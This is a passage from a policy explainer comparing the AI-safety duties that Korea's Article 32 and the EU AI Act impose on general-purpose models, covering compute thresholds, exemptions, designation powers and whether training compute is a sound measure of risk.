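|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Above the threshold | Duties apply only if the system also meets MSIT's criteria | Duties apply unless the developer shows that the model does not pose systemic risk |
| Below the threshold | No duties under Article 32 | The European Commission can still designate the model |
| Model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations | No duties under Article 32 | Presumed to pose systemic risk |

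In the EU, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. If that fails, it must test the model, including by having people try to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and other security threats.

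The EU has further rules for general-purpose models of any risk level. Their developers generally have to prepare technical documents, help companies that build on the model understand it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. These rules began to apply to new models in August 2025, and the postponement of the EU's high-risk duties did not change that.

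In Korea, the same developer would have no duties under Article 32. It would still have to label the output if it offered the model as a chatbot, and a company using the model to screen loan applications might have high-impact duties. But those rules apply to particular services, and neither would require the developer to investigate whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

### Is compute a good measure of risk?

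Compute has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so it knows early whether to prepare for extra duties. Compute is also easier to check than a claim that a model is "safe" or "advanced", and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

ITIF's Korean report extends its complaint about paperwork to the compute threshold. A deeper problem with the threshold is that the training compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, because developers find better training methods and can train a small model on the answers of a larger one. A model can also do better on hard problems by spending more time on each answer, which adds nothing to its training compute. So a model below the threshold may be more dangerous than an older one above it.

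The usual reply is that a threshold only selects models for closer examination. Testing every model thoroughly would be impractical, and a rough filter is better than finding out which models needed testing only after an accident. This is a good defence as long as regulators can correct the filter's mistakes.

The EU allows exceptions to its compute threshold in both directions. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is harmless enough to escape the extra duties, and the Commission can designate a model below it, using evidence such as the model's abilities and number of users. Korea's extra criteria can only exempt models that meet its compute threshold. MSIT therefore cannot use Article 32 to cover a dangerous model trained with less compute, although Kim Seong-won's bill on high-risk models could give the state another way to regulate it.

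MSIT's criteria also reduce the certainty that a numerical threshold was supposed to give companies. A developer can calculate that its model has passed 10^26 operations and still not know whether the safety duties apply. Lowering the threshold to the EU's level would cover more models, but it would not resolve this uncertainty or allow MSIT to act on a small model that turned out to be dangerous.
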